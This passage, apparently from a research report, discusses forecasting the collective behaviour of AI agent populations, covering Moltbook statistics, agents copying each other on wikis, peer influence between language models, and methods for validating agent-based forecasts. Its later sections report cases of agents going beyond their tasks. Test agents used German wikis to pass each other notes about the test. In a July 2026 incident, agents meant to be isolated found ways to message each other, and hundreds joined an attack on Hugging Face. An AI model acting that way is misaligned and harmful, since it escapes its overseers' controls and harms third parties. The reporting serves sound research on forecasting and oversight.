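A large public record of such agents comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. As on Reddit, users write posts in topic-based communities, comment on them and vote them up or down, but the users are AI agents. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that 184,909 agents had written by 6 October 2026. They excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of the stored comments.

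### How Moltbook compares with human communities

Most of the comparison concerns power laws, in which one quantity grows in proportion to another raised to a fixed exponent. On Reddit, the exponent relating upvotes to comments is about 1, so a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook the exponent is 0.79, so ten times as many comments come with only about six times as many upvotes.

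| Exponent for | Moltbook | Human communities |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes as comments increase | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Direct replies as comments increase | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| How rare heavily discussed posts are | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| How rare communities with many subscribers are | 2.40 | about 1.86 (Reddit) |
| How fast growth in comments slows with a post's age | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

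In the two rows about rarity, a higher exponent means that very large values are less common. Among posts with at least 100 comments, raising the comment count tenfold cuts the number of posts that reach it by a factor of about 17 on Moltbook, compared with 5 to 8 on Reddit.

The last row describes the average percentage by which a discussion grows in half an hour. De Marzo and colleagues consider the exponent of −1.23 close to the human value, but the difference matters over a long period. If a discussion is growing at 50% an hour when it is one hour old, then by the time it is 100 hours old it will have ten times as many comments with an exponent of −1, but only about four times as many with −1.23.

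The upvote exponent is the clearest departure from human behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues tested four possible explanations: that large discussions attract more downvotes, that agents vote for well-known authors, that votes stop arriving before comments do, and that contentious posts attract replies without approval. None of these accounted for the difference, and its cause is still unknown. The exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 in every subset of the data.

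Some regularities lasted longer than others. The distribution of how long discussions stayed active was similar for posts from each month between February and August. But the number of comments per post followed a clean power law only during the launch. A lognormal curve fits the whole period better, so extrapolating from the launch would have predicted too many very large discussions.

### What a forecaster could have predicted in January

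A forecaster could have used the human exponents to predict activity on Moltbook before it opened. The forecast would have been about right for replies and roughly right for how attention fades, but badly off for upvotes. As a discussion grows from 10 comments to 1,000, the human exponent implies 100 times as many upvotes, while the Moltbook exponent implies only 38 times as many.

This forecast needs no model of agents, so it is the baseline that an agent-based model would have had to beat. Matching these power laws would be only weak evidence for such a model, as matching stylised facts is in economics.

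A forecaster also could not have used the human exponents to predict how busy the site would be. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than a factor of ten. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a dataset covering the first month, that posts from a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 made up 96% of everything agents posted on 9 February. In January, a forecaster could at most have assigned a probability to some kind of flood of posts, based on how often such floods hit other platforms.

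To build an agent-based model, the forecaster would have needed to measure the agents' response functions. Moltbook's agents run on the same software framework, OpenClaw, but follow instructions that thousands of people wrote. The forecaster would therefore have needed a sample of agents with their real instructions, but there were no such agents to sample before the launch.

### Do the agents influence one another?

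Li, Li and Zhou (2026) came close to concluding, in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, that agents on Moltbook ignore one another. If they do, a forecaster can treat each agent separately, without modelling their interaction. The researchers represented the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and split each agent's posts into successive batches. If agents learn from approval, each batch should resemble the most popular posts in the previous batch more than the least popular ones. It did not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

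They also compared agents' posts before and after the agents commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones. No agents stayed influential, since the accounts at the centre of the comment network changed from day to day.

Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion about approval. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. For the more popular agents this share tended to be above half, which they take as a sign that upvotes encourage agents to post more. But an agent's most upvoted post may have come early, when far more agents were around to vote. Most of the agent's posts would then have come after it even if the agent had ignored the votes. Shuffling the votes, as Li and colleagues did, would not entirely remove this problem, but comparing agents that joined on the same day would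 help.

The two studies also measured different behaviour, and an agent can post more often without changing its subject. Feng and colleagues also found influence within individual discussions, where early hostility made later hostility more likely. Li and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they tested for lasting changes in an agent's own posts. Their test also required agents with many posts, while the average agent in Feng and colleagues' data wrote seven.

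A reasonable starting model for Moltbook would therefore have agents react to the current discussion and then return to their usual subjects. This model would be simpler than those for the laboratory groups, where influence accumulates from round to round. It might fail on another platform, or on Moltbook itself if operators gave their agents better memories.

### The people behind the agents

Anyone with an agent's access key could post in its name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish such posts from the agents' own. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes every few hours, reads the site and decides whether to post. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. This ratio is near 0 when posts are evenly spaced and large when their timing is erratic. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below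 0.5, which Li classed as autonomous, and 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

These shares depend heavily on how agents decide whether to post. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, its score is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half of the time scores 0.71, which is in the ambiguous middle range even though no human is involved. If its chance of posting also varies, perhaps because some topics make it more likely to post, it can score above 1. So 15.3% is probably too low an estimate of the share of agents that act on their own.

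Better evidence came from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Afterwards, operators had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. One would expect this if people were paying close attention to those agents, but it does not show that people wrote the posts.

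De Marzo and colleagues argue that people could not have directed so many interactions one by one. That is plausible, but a few people can have a large effect. Li reports that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in his data until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. Forecasting the number of comments would have required predicting the platform's decision.

A population of agents with shared operators is also less predictable than the same number of independent agents. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. If each person gave all their agents the same instructions, the random error in a forecast would be about as large as for 17,000 independent agents. It would be larger if a few people owned most of the agents.

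### Agents that copied what they saw

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit some small German wikis and used them to leave one another notes about the test. Each agent ran for about an hour or two and remembered nothing from earlier runs. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies the complete record of edits. This record is unusually useful for modelling because it preserves what an agent could see before it wrote.

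Agents mostly copied other agents' choice of page, in proportion to the edits they could see. A page with a fifth of the latest 100 edits had about a one-in-five chance of attracting the next agent. The researchers built a small agent-based model of this behavior, in which a newcomer creates a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the latest 100 edits at random and writes on the same page. In the model, 8.4% of pages attracted at least 10 usernames and 0.5% attracted at least 40, compared with 9.7% and 0.7% in the actual record.

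This match is fairly strong evidence for the copying rule, because the 0.26 is how often agents created pages and nobody adjusted it to fit the page sizes. However, the model also used the recorded number of edits each username made and the number of pages each one edited, which a forecaster would not have known.

A similar model for usernames is less convincing. Agents built their names from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". In the model, 7% of pieces are new and agents copy the rest from the last 30 names. The model's most common piece appears 477 times, compared with 432 in the record, and the model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256. The researchers chose the 7% to fit these two counts, so only the rest of the distribution tests the model.

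When two ways of writing something competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test, the probability that an agent chose the first was

P = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ

where ρ is the share of the first form on the page. The constant μ₁ is the chance of writing the first form when only the second is visible, and μ₂ is the reverse. The two constants added up to 0.09 on average for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation, for which agents had preferences of their own.

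Unlike the S-shaped curve from the majority-following experiments, this line does not amplify a majority. If both constants are small and 60% of the examples on a page use "R4", about 60% of newcomers will use it. There is no tipping point, and early chance differences can last a long time. A forecaster could have predicted that each page would develop its own style, but not which style. Because the response is nearly linear, replacing what individual agents see with an average would cause little bias.

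To make this forecast in April, OpenAI could have shown its agents sample pages and measured how often they copied capitalisation or number formats, but it could not have measured responses to terms that agents had yet to invent. De Marzo and colleagues compared their models with the same episode they had fitted them to. Recording a forecast before the outcomes were known would be a much harder test, and none of the studies of the wiki or of Moltbook described here did so.

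### Groups that mix language models

The wiki's agents all came from one company. Elsewhere, agents running on different language models may interact, but most laboratory measurements use copies of a single model. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven open models influence one another. Two agents first classified the same text, for instance as sarcastic or literal. If they disagreed, one of them (the listener) saw the other's answer and explanation and classified the text again. The researchers repeated each step ten times and scored how far the listener's probabilities moved towards the other agent's answer, from 0 for no movement to 1 for the largest possible.

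Among the four largest models, most scores were above 0.5. Models that answered consistently on their own did not necessarily hold their positions under influence. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten repetitions for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most easily influenced, with an average score of 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B gave mixed answers for 58% of those texts and scored 0.28. Across the four models and three tasks, consistent models tended to be more easily influenced, but four models are too few to establish a general rule. Larger models had no systematic advantage in persuading models of a different size.

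Measurements made among copies of one model may not carry over to a group of different models. GPT-OSS 20B was between 17% and 79% less easily influenced by other models than by copies of itself, depending on the task. Llama 70B was between 13% and 27% more easily influenced by other models. Sometimes a model became more committed to its first answer after seeing the opposite answer.

Laustsen and colleagues conclude that one has to test models in the combinations in which they will operate. For seven models, this means 49 pairings of listener and speaker for each task. Their results suggest that a forecaster short of money could instead test each listener against a typical mixture of speakers, because scores varied much more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). This would miss some differences between pairs, and the experiment covers only a single exchange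 between two agents.

With that approximation, the equation for majority-following groups extends easily to mixtures. If a fraction r of the agents have majority force β₂ and the rest have β₁, the mean opinion m settles where

m = (1 − r) tanh(β₁m) + r tanh(β₂m)

If three quarters of the agents follow majorities strongly (β₁ = 1.5) and the rest weakly (β₂ = 0.5), the larger side ends up with about 81% of the group. Using the average force of 1.25 for every agent would raise the forecast to 86%, because the agents' response is nonlinear.

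### When a measured response expires

Operators also replace their models. The research organisation Epoch AI has tracked which language model leads its index of capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. Many operators keep an older model after it loses the lead because it is cheap or because their software depends on it. But for operators who always want the best model, a measurement of how their agents respond could be obsolete within two months, and making that measurement takes time.

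A new model may respond very differently from the one it replaces. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B never gave in to peers with the opposite opinion, while Llama 3.1 70B gave in every time in one condition. These models differ in size rather than age, but an operator could easily upgrade from one to the other.

Even the shape of the response may change. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models, and all moved towards other participants' answers on several types of question, though by different amounts. Within a given model, the effect did not always grow when the number of other participants rose from five to ten. Under the tanh curve, a larger majority always has more influence, so fitting a new β to such a model might not be enough.

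The equation for mixtures shows how replacing models could affect a group, for example if all agents start with β = 1.5 and operators gradually switch to a model with β = 0.5.

| Share of agents replaced | Larger side's share of the group |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 50% or more | 50% |

The majority disappears once half of the agents have switched, because the average force then falls to 1. Forecasts based on the old measurement would be 12 percentage points too high when a quarter of the agents had switched and 43 points too high when half had. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to know which models the agents run on, but Moltbook's agents do not have to disclose that. Repeating a small part of the measurement at regular intervals would at least show that something had changed.

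### Memory and hidden connections

Memory makes agents harder to measure. In the two-word naming game, extending the memory from five interactions to 20 would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.5 trillion. Agents that store free text have no fixed number of possible memories, so a forecaster has to guess which parts of the memory matter.

Erasing the agents' memories does not necessarily solve this. The wiki's agents forgot everything between runs, but unlike the memoryless agents in the cascade experiments, they could leave notes. Their pages stayed readable for days, and agents that started later picked up conventions from them. The wiki's contents would have been as important to a forecast as the agents' prompts.

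The connections between agents may also be hard to see. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can see through a network from how much each source shapes its beliefs. On the wiki, agents followed the list of latest edits, which connected any page to whatever someone had just edited. A forecaster who took the links between pages as the network would have expected almost no influence between them, because there were few links and 88% of pages had no incoming link. Moltbook has the opposite problem, since it has millions of recorded comments but little sign that they changed what the commenters later wrote about.

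Hidden influence can greatly increase the uncertainty of a forecast. Suppose 1,000 agents each start with an independent estimate of some quantity, and the group's final estimate is a weighted average of these. If all agents have equal weight, the variance of the group's estimate is a thousandth of an individual's. But with the same visible network, ten agents could share all the weight equally. The variance would then be a tenth of an individual's, 100 times as large as when all agents have equal weight.

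### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

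At most a few percent of all the agents launched took part, but about 58% of those that exchanged messages did, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began. An agent's chance of joining therefore depended heavily on whether it had found the others and was still running when the attack began. Averaging over all the agents launched would have made the behaviour look rare.

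To predict the number of participants, a forecaster would first have needed to know that the agents could communicate. OpenAI had intended them not to, so a model based on the test's design would have contained no links between agents. The forecaster would also have needed the share of tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because the agents that looked for another way and found the other agents usually had such tasks. The test's developers estimate this share at 30% to 40%.

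Participation also depended on when agents started and stopped. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, which brought many newcomers. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at about the same time, and activity then dropped sharply. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped. A simulation with the right response function but the wrong start and end times could have been off by hundreds of participants.

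The response function would have been difficult to obtain. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not query the internal model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident. Outsiders can still fit a rule to the recorded messages, but they cannot measure how the internal model would have reacted in situations that never arose. The agents also had different roles, and one sent roughly a tenth of all assignments between agents while it was active. An agent-based model that treats agents as interchangeable would leave out such an organiser.

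The outcome surprised at least one of the people who later investigated it (Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). The attack would have been hard to include in a model's list of possible actions beforehand, but a broader category, such as joining other agents in work outside the assigned task, would have been easier to include and measure.

OpenAI could have measured this before July by deliberately connecting a few dozen copies of the model in a secure environment and counting how many joined in when others proposed such work. Suppose 90% had joined in, and OpenAI had put the probability of agents connecting by accident at 2%. The forecast probability that a given agent would connect by accident and join in would then have been 1.8%. That figure would have been reassuringly low almost entirely because of the 2%, which is a judgement about computer security that no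 simulation of the agents' social behaviour could have checked.

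## Testing a forecasting model before relying on it

A forecaster can find many of a model's faults before anyone acts on its forecasts. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a coding error or a badly measured response would make the more demanding ones meaningless. The natural order is to check the code, measure the agents' responses again under reworded prompts, compare rollouts with full simulations, change the conditions one at a time, and finally forecast a live population before anyone knows the outcome.

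### Code and prompts

Some code checks don't need a language model. If nobody shares a post at the start, a cascade program should end with no sharers. If every agent shares with probability 1, the post should reach everyone connected to an initial sharer. A program that fails either check has a bug, even if its forecasts look plausible.

Language models need their own checks because they can misunderstand a task or fail to answer. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds one LLM agent to Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents move if too few of their neighbours are in their group. The other agents recognise their group by a label. The LLM agent's prompt puts it on a team that likes only blue or only red, and each neighbour sends it the message "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". It has to call one function for each similar neighbour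 and another for each different one.

Before running the simulation, Blando and colleagues tested four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on this task. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the wrong function every time it had to classify the single message "The sky is beautiful". The 2-billion version got stuck when it had three neighbours. The 4-billion and 9-billion versions passed every check. Without these checks, a forecaster might have mistaken the small models' errors for social behaviour.

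The next test is to reword the prompt without changing the decision it asks for, and measure the response again. The test fails if the response changes by more than chance would explain, as it did when two of five wordings changed how strongly Llama 3 70B followed majorities. Even then, an operator who always uses the same prompt needs only the response to that prompt. But if thousands of operators write their own prompts, the forecaster should measure a sample of the real ones and include the variation between them in the forecast's stated uncertainty.

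Other settings can matter as much as the wording. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, warn that comparing two hand-picked configurations can reverse which design looks better. They simulated about 12,000 people leaving a university ceremony and scored each design over a range of plausible settings. Their first LLM-based version matched people's walking directions better than a conventional crowd model did, but it did worse on the number of people in an area and their positions, a trade-off that a single overall score could have hidden.

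Zhao and colleagues compared every setting with videos of the 2025 and 2026 ceremonies and scored it by the larger of the two errors. This makes it harder for a setting to score well by matching chance features of one year. But they used both videos to judge which settings were best, so an independent test would need a third ceremony.

### How many queries and runs are enough

If an agent takes an action with probability p, the share measured in n queries has a standard error of

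√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is √(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035 for 200 queries. A measured response of 0.50 is therefore compatible with true values from about 0.43 to 0.57.

Comparing two wordings takes more queries because both measurements contain errors. With 200 queries each, a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance. Reducing this limit to 3 points would take about 2,100 queries for each wording. If the forecaster compares the wordings in 100 different situations, they will appear to differ in about five by chance alone.

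Suppose a disastrous cascade is rare enough that none occurs in 300 runs. If such a cascade has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. We can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and an operator with 1,000 similar groups might still have ten disasters. For n runs with no cascade, the limit is about 3/n, so bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

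The same rule applies to queries and code checks. If an agent never answers YES in 200 queries, the true probability of YES could still be 1.5%. Blando and colleagues ran each check three times per team, and three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

A forecaster also learns more about a model's average error by testing new questions than by repeating runs on the same ones. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between questions and 6 points between runs on the same question. If the forecaster tests ten questions four times each, the average error has a standard error of 2.1 points. Testing 40 questions once each reduces this to 1.3 points with the same number of runs. Testing the original ten questions 400 times each would still leave a standard error of 1.9 points.

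### What statistical model checking guarantees

Statistical model checking can determine how many runs a simulation needs. A program restarts the simulation with a new random seed, advances it step by step and records a quantity of interest. It repeats this until the confidence interval for the average is as narrow as the user requires. The program does not need to inspect the agents' rules, so the method also works for LLM agents.

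Blando and colleagues used this method to estimate the share of agents content with their neighbourhood at each of 60 steps. They needed 20 runs to get 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1. The share rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1, and they found no difference in statistical tests between the original and the version with one LLM agent. The original took about 2 seconds to analyse, while the LLM version took almost two and a half hours.

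An interval calculated this way will contain the simulation's own true average about 95% of the time. This rate applies to each interval separately, so about three out of 60 intervals should miss. The intervals account only for the randomness inside the simulation. If the agents' responses are wrong, the method will produce an equally narrow interval around the wrong number.

The comparison was very unlikely to show a difference. The simulation has about 320 agents, so the single LLM agent can change the share of content agents by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the intervals could be 10 points wide. The result is therefore little evidence about how a population of only LLM agents would behave.

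### Rollouts against full simulations

Once the measured responses pass their tests, the forecaster can run the surrogate from the initial state and compare it with full LLM simulations that were not used to build it. A surrogate can pass every one-step test and still fail this one because its errors compound over successive steps.

*Asking the Oracle* (Hassan, Arroyo and colleagues, 2013) recommends splitting the data into three parts, as professional forecasters do. The modeller fits the model to one part, uses another to choose between versions, and keeps the last to measure the chosen version's accuracy. The last part is necessary because the version that scores best on the second part usually does so partly by luck. Suppose nine versions are equally accurate, but chance makes their measured errors vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The best of the nine will look,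 on average, about 4.5 points more accurate than it is.

Full simulations also vary by chance, so a few runs are a weak test. If three of five new runs end in consensus, the true probability of consensus could plausibly be 30% or 80%.

### Five baselines

Comparing a model with several baselines helps to show which of its parts are worth having.

| Baseline | How it forecasts | What it suggests if it wins |
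|---|---|---|
| No change | Everything stays as it is now | The model adds nothing at this horizon |
| No interaction | Each agent follows its own leanings | Agents have little influence on one another, or the model misrepresents it |
| Population average | Each agent responds to the average of the whole group | The network matters little, or the model misrepresents it |
| Regression | A formula fitted to past groups gives the outcome directly | Simulating individual agents is unnecessary |
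| Human forecasters | Informed people state probabilities | The model may save time but does not improve accuracy |

El and colleagues used the first three. Their simplest network rule often lost to the population average, which revealed that it misrepresented unfriendly contacts.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) provides a candidate for the regression. It fitted a formula to 260 results on how well different arrangements of AI agents perform tasks. On the kinds of task used in the fitting, the formula picked the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting. It was much less reliable at predicting absolute success rates on a new kind of task. An operator who only wants to choose between arrangements for familiar work may therefore not need a simulation.

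That study predicts success at tasks rather than emergent behaviour, but a forecaster could use the same approach for cascades. For example, a formula might predict a post's final reach from the number of initial sharers, the average number of contacts and a few measured responses. Hassan and colleagues point out that simple correlations may outperform an agent-based model if the user cares only about what will happen, not how. An agent-based model is more likely to outperform them when conditions differ from those in past data, so the comparison should include such conditions.

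Human forecasters should receive the same information as the model, including the measured responses. The Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes predictions over several rounds, is an established way to collect their forecasts. The main forecasting studies of LLM groups compared their models with formulas and simpler models, so it is unclear whether an informed person could do as well.

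### Why matching the group's total is not enough

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment using LLM agents. In each round, players on a network chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all their neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, they earned 7 points each. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

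The researchers first tested nine language models on a grid of 625 players, each with four neighbours. The models produced very different levels of cooperation, so the researchers chose the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the remaining analyses.

Cooperation among the Llama agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people. On the grid, the agents cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%, so the levels matched only roughly. Even this comparison is biased in the model's favour, because the researchers had picked it as the best of nine using the same human data.

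The agents matched people's individual behaviour less well. On the grid, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. Just after defecting, agents also responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people. On a second network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, a model in which everyone cooperates with the same fixed probability came closer to the human spread of cooperation rates than the LLM agents did. But that model had an advantage because it used the average from the human data.

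Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random improved several measures, including how closely the rises and falls in cooperation on the two fixed networks followed those in the human data. Someone who looked only at the trend might have concluded that the random players had made the simulation realistic, but its decision rules still differed from people's.

These results concern LLM agents used as stand-ins for people, but a surrogate for LLM agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 30% of the agents in a mixed group cooperate. In one surrogate, each agent cooperates with probability 0.3 whatever the others do. In another, each agent cooperates with probability 0.12 + 0.6x, where x is the share of the group that cooperates. Both reproduce the 30% rate, because 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.3.

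Now an operator instructs a fifth of the agents to cooperate always. The surrogate with the fixed probability forecasts that 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% will cooperate. In the rival surrogate, the extra cooperators encourage the others, and the share settles where

x = 0.2 + 0.8(0.12 + 0.6x)

which gives 57%. The total in the original group could not have shown which surrogate was right. A forecaster who wants to predict the effect of an intervention therefore has to test how agents respond to one another, and preferably also test the model on groups in which someone has intervened.

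### Changing one condition at a time

A model that works under the conditions it was built for may fail under others. If forecasters change the question, the network and the language model together, they cannot tell which change caused a failure. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* describes conflicting results. One study found that LLM agents do not reach the consensus predicted by the DeGroot model, in which agents average their neighbours' opinions, while others found that this model or a close relative describes small groups of LLMs. Each result may be correct for the agents tested in that study.

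The forecaster tests the model on a new question while keeping the agents and the network the same. If the forecast gets much worse, the model has probably learned the agents' leanings on the old questions rather than a general rule for how they respond.

Baumann and Starnini show how to isolate one feature of a network. They started with a network in which every agent has seven contacts, then moved links step by step so that some agents had more contacts and others fewer, while the average stayed at seven. Forecasts that ignored an agent's number of contacts were exact at the start. By the end, their average error in final cascade size was 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini calculated these errors with mean-field theory instead of running LLM agents, but the same design would work with LLM agents. Moving to new random networks had a much smaller effect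 on El and colleagues' best rule, lowering its balanced accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

Changing the group's size can weaken or reverse an effect. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) presents an audit that forecasts such changes. In an existing set of cooperation simulations, the audit predicted that an effect would change sign between 20 and 40 agents, and all twenty values it predicted matched the results. For a model of agents with limited memory, it predicted the right type of curve but placed the crossover at a group size 2 to 2.5 times too small. With an error that large, a change forecast for 100 agents would happen at 200 to 250, so an operator with 150 agents would wrongly expect it to have happened already.

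Switching to a new version of a language model is the change most likely to invalidate a forecast. In a study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, modified versions of Llama models cooperated at different levels from the originals. The forecaster should measure a new version's responses before using it in the simulation, then check whether the rest of the forecasting model still works.

To test a mixture, the forecaster measures each language model separately, forecasts a group that combines them, and then runs that group to check the forecast. The forecast will fail if agents treat other language models differently from copies of themselves. El and colleagues tested a group with two language models, but they fitted their rule to conversations from that same group, so they did not test whether separate measurements of each model can predict a mixture.

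A model that passes each of these tests may still fail when two conditions change together. If the real population will differ in both its network and its language models, at least one test should change both.

### Forecasts registered before the outcome

The hardest test is to forecast a live population and register the forecast before the outcome. The record should include the baseline, the scoring rule, the code, and the circumstances that would void the forecast, such as the operator replacing the language model. Otherwise, the forecaster can explain away a failure.

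Agent-based modellers have rarely made correct forecasts in advance. Hassan and colleagues recount that in 2009 Scott Moss asked a mailing list of simulation researchers for any example of a model that had correctly forecast a social policy's effects before the policy took effect. Nobody could provide one, even after long discussions.

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* fixed its predictions in advance. The researchers chose the settings for the twenty values before running the simulations, and filed another prediction before testing a second family of language models. However, the twenty values came from a deterministic program, so their match with the predictions confirms the mathematics rather than an ability to forecast a live population. For one grid of LLM agents, the audit gave no forecast until the researchers had separately measured the agents'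 biases and their influence on one another. This is useful because a model that always gives a number will give one even when the necessary measurements are missing.

If a registered forecast turns out wrong, rerunning the model under the actual conditions, as with the epidemic scenarios, can help show why. Suppose the model forecast 2,000 participants on the assumption that 10,000 agents would be running, but only 4,000 were running and 800 took part. If the model gives about 800 when rerun with 4,000 agents, the error came from the assumption. If it still gives 2,000, the model itself is wrong. For this reason, Hassan and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy under both the assumed and the actual conditions, but comparing a model with its rivals only on forecasts made without later information.

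A few correct forecasts prove little. Suppose each event has a true probability of 70%, the model forecasts 70%, and the baseline forecasts 60%. On average, the model's Brier score is better by only 0.01 per event, and this lead typically takes about 340 independent events to reach twice its standard error. With one outcome a week, that would take more than six years. Operators who run many similar groups can collect this evidence much faster. A larger advantage also takes fewer events to detect, about 85 if the baseline forecasts 50%.

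### How researchers usually validate LLM simulations

Most LLM simulations have had much weaker tests than these. Larooij and Törnberg searched for papers up to March 2025 and reviewed 35 that used groups of LLM agents to simulate people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people whether the agents' behaviour was believable or observing that it resembled a familiar social pattern. In 22 papers, the main evidence was subjective. Some researchers asked a language model to judge how realistic the agents were.

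Most of the papers also used a single run, and Larooij and Törnberg found no adequate sensitivity analysis in any of them. A sensitivity analysis varies a model's settings to see which ones change the result. Computing time is part of the reason, since Schelling's model takes a long time to run with even one LLM agent.

Numerical comparisons with real data can also test the wrong thing. Researchers often simulate a social media platform to study how its algorithms affect users, but validate the simulation by comparing the agents' writing style with that of human users. The algorithms' effects depend much more on when users react and to whom. Larooij and Törnberg argue that researchers should show that what they validate is relevant to the simulation's purpose.

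Running a model only once or skipping sensitivity analysis is just as harmful when the model simulates an AI population. The forecasting studies by El and colleagues and by Baumann and Starnini at least used repeated runs.

### How much validation exploratory use requires

Some modellers think these standards are too strict for simulations that only explore possibilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates AI companies, benchmark makers, customers and regulators, and calls its simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". One hypothesis is that keeping benchmark questions private narrows the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widens it on a few. Other researchers could check this against real benchmarks.

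Larooij and Törnberg doubt that LLM agents are suitable even for exploration. Schelling's model is useful without being realistic because anyone can see how its simple rule produces segregation. LLM simulations lack this simplicity, and nobody has yet shown that they are realistic enough to be useful without it.

This objection is weaker for AI populations, because the simulated agents can be the same systems as the real ones and so don't need to imitate people. Their behaviour is still hard to explain, but researchers can change one part of the prompt at a time and observe the effect. The objection applies more fully to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, where LLM agents stand in for organisations run by people.

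Stronger claims should get more validation. Hassan and colleagues cite the simulation researcher Troitzsch, who distinguishes between predicting what kinds of behaviour a system can show, what kind it is likely to show soon, and what state it will reach by a certain date. A few runs can show that a group of agents can form a cartel, but claiming that next month's agents have a 30% chance of forming one requires all of the tests above.

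How much testing a simulation needs also depends on how its result will be used. If researchers will test a hypothesis before anyone acts on it, a wrong hypothesis wastes only the effort of testing it. The simulation is then worth using if its hypotheses are right more often than the ones people would have thought of without it. Even so, its makers should repeat the runs and find out which assumptions the result depends on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* does some of this by also running the simulation with simple rules in place of the LLMs, and acknowledges that the structure of the model partly determines the gap it measures. But if a regulator changes a policy because of the simulation without first testing the hypothesis, the regulator is using the simulation as a forecast and should hold it to the same standard as other forecasts.

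### Which tests the main studies have passed

None of the studies in the table forecast a live population. A dash marks a test that is missing from a study's main results.

| Study | Reworded prompts | Full LLM simulations | Simple baselines | New conditions | Forecast fixed before the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues (majority-following) | Failed for Llama 3 70B with two of five wordings | Passed on whether and how fast groups agree | – | Failed on group size for most models unless measured again | – |
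| Flint and colleagues (naming game) | – | Passed for three combinations of model and word pair, with few runs | Compared a hand-written rule only with the surrogate | Passed on group size | – |
| Baumann and Starnini (cascades) | – | Mostly passed, but two posts spread slightly earlier than forecast | Beat the average response, except for one post on two networks | Passed on three types of network | – |
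| El and colleagues (recorded conversations) | – | Partly passed, with 61–77% balanced accuracy in rollouts | Passed on balanced accuracy, but mostly failed on plain accuracy | Passed on new questions and random networks | – |
| Itkin (24 new statements) | – | Mixed, with large errors for Qwen after three rounds | Lost to the two-state model for Qwen after three rounds | Mixed on new statements | Yes, for laboratory groups |
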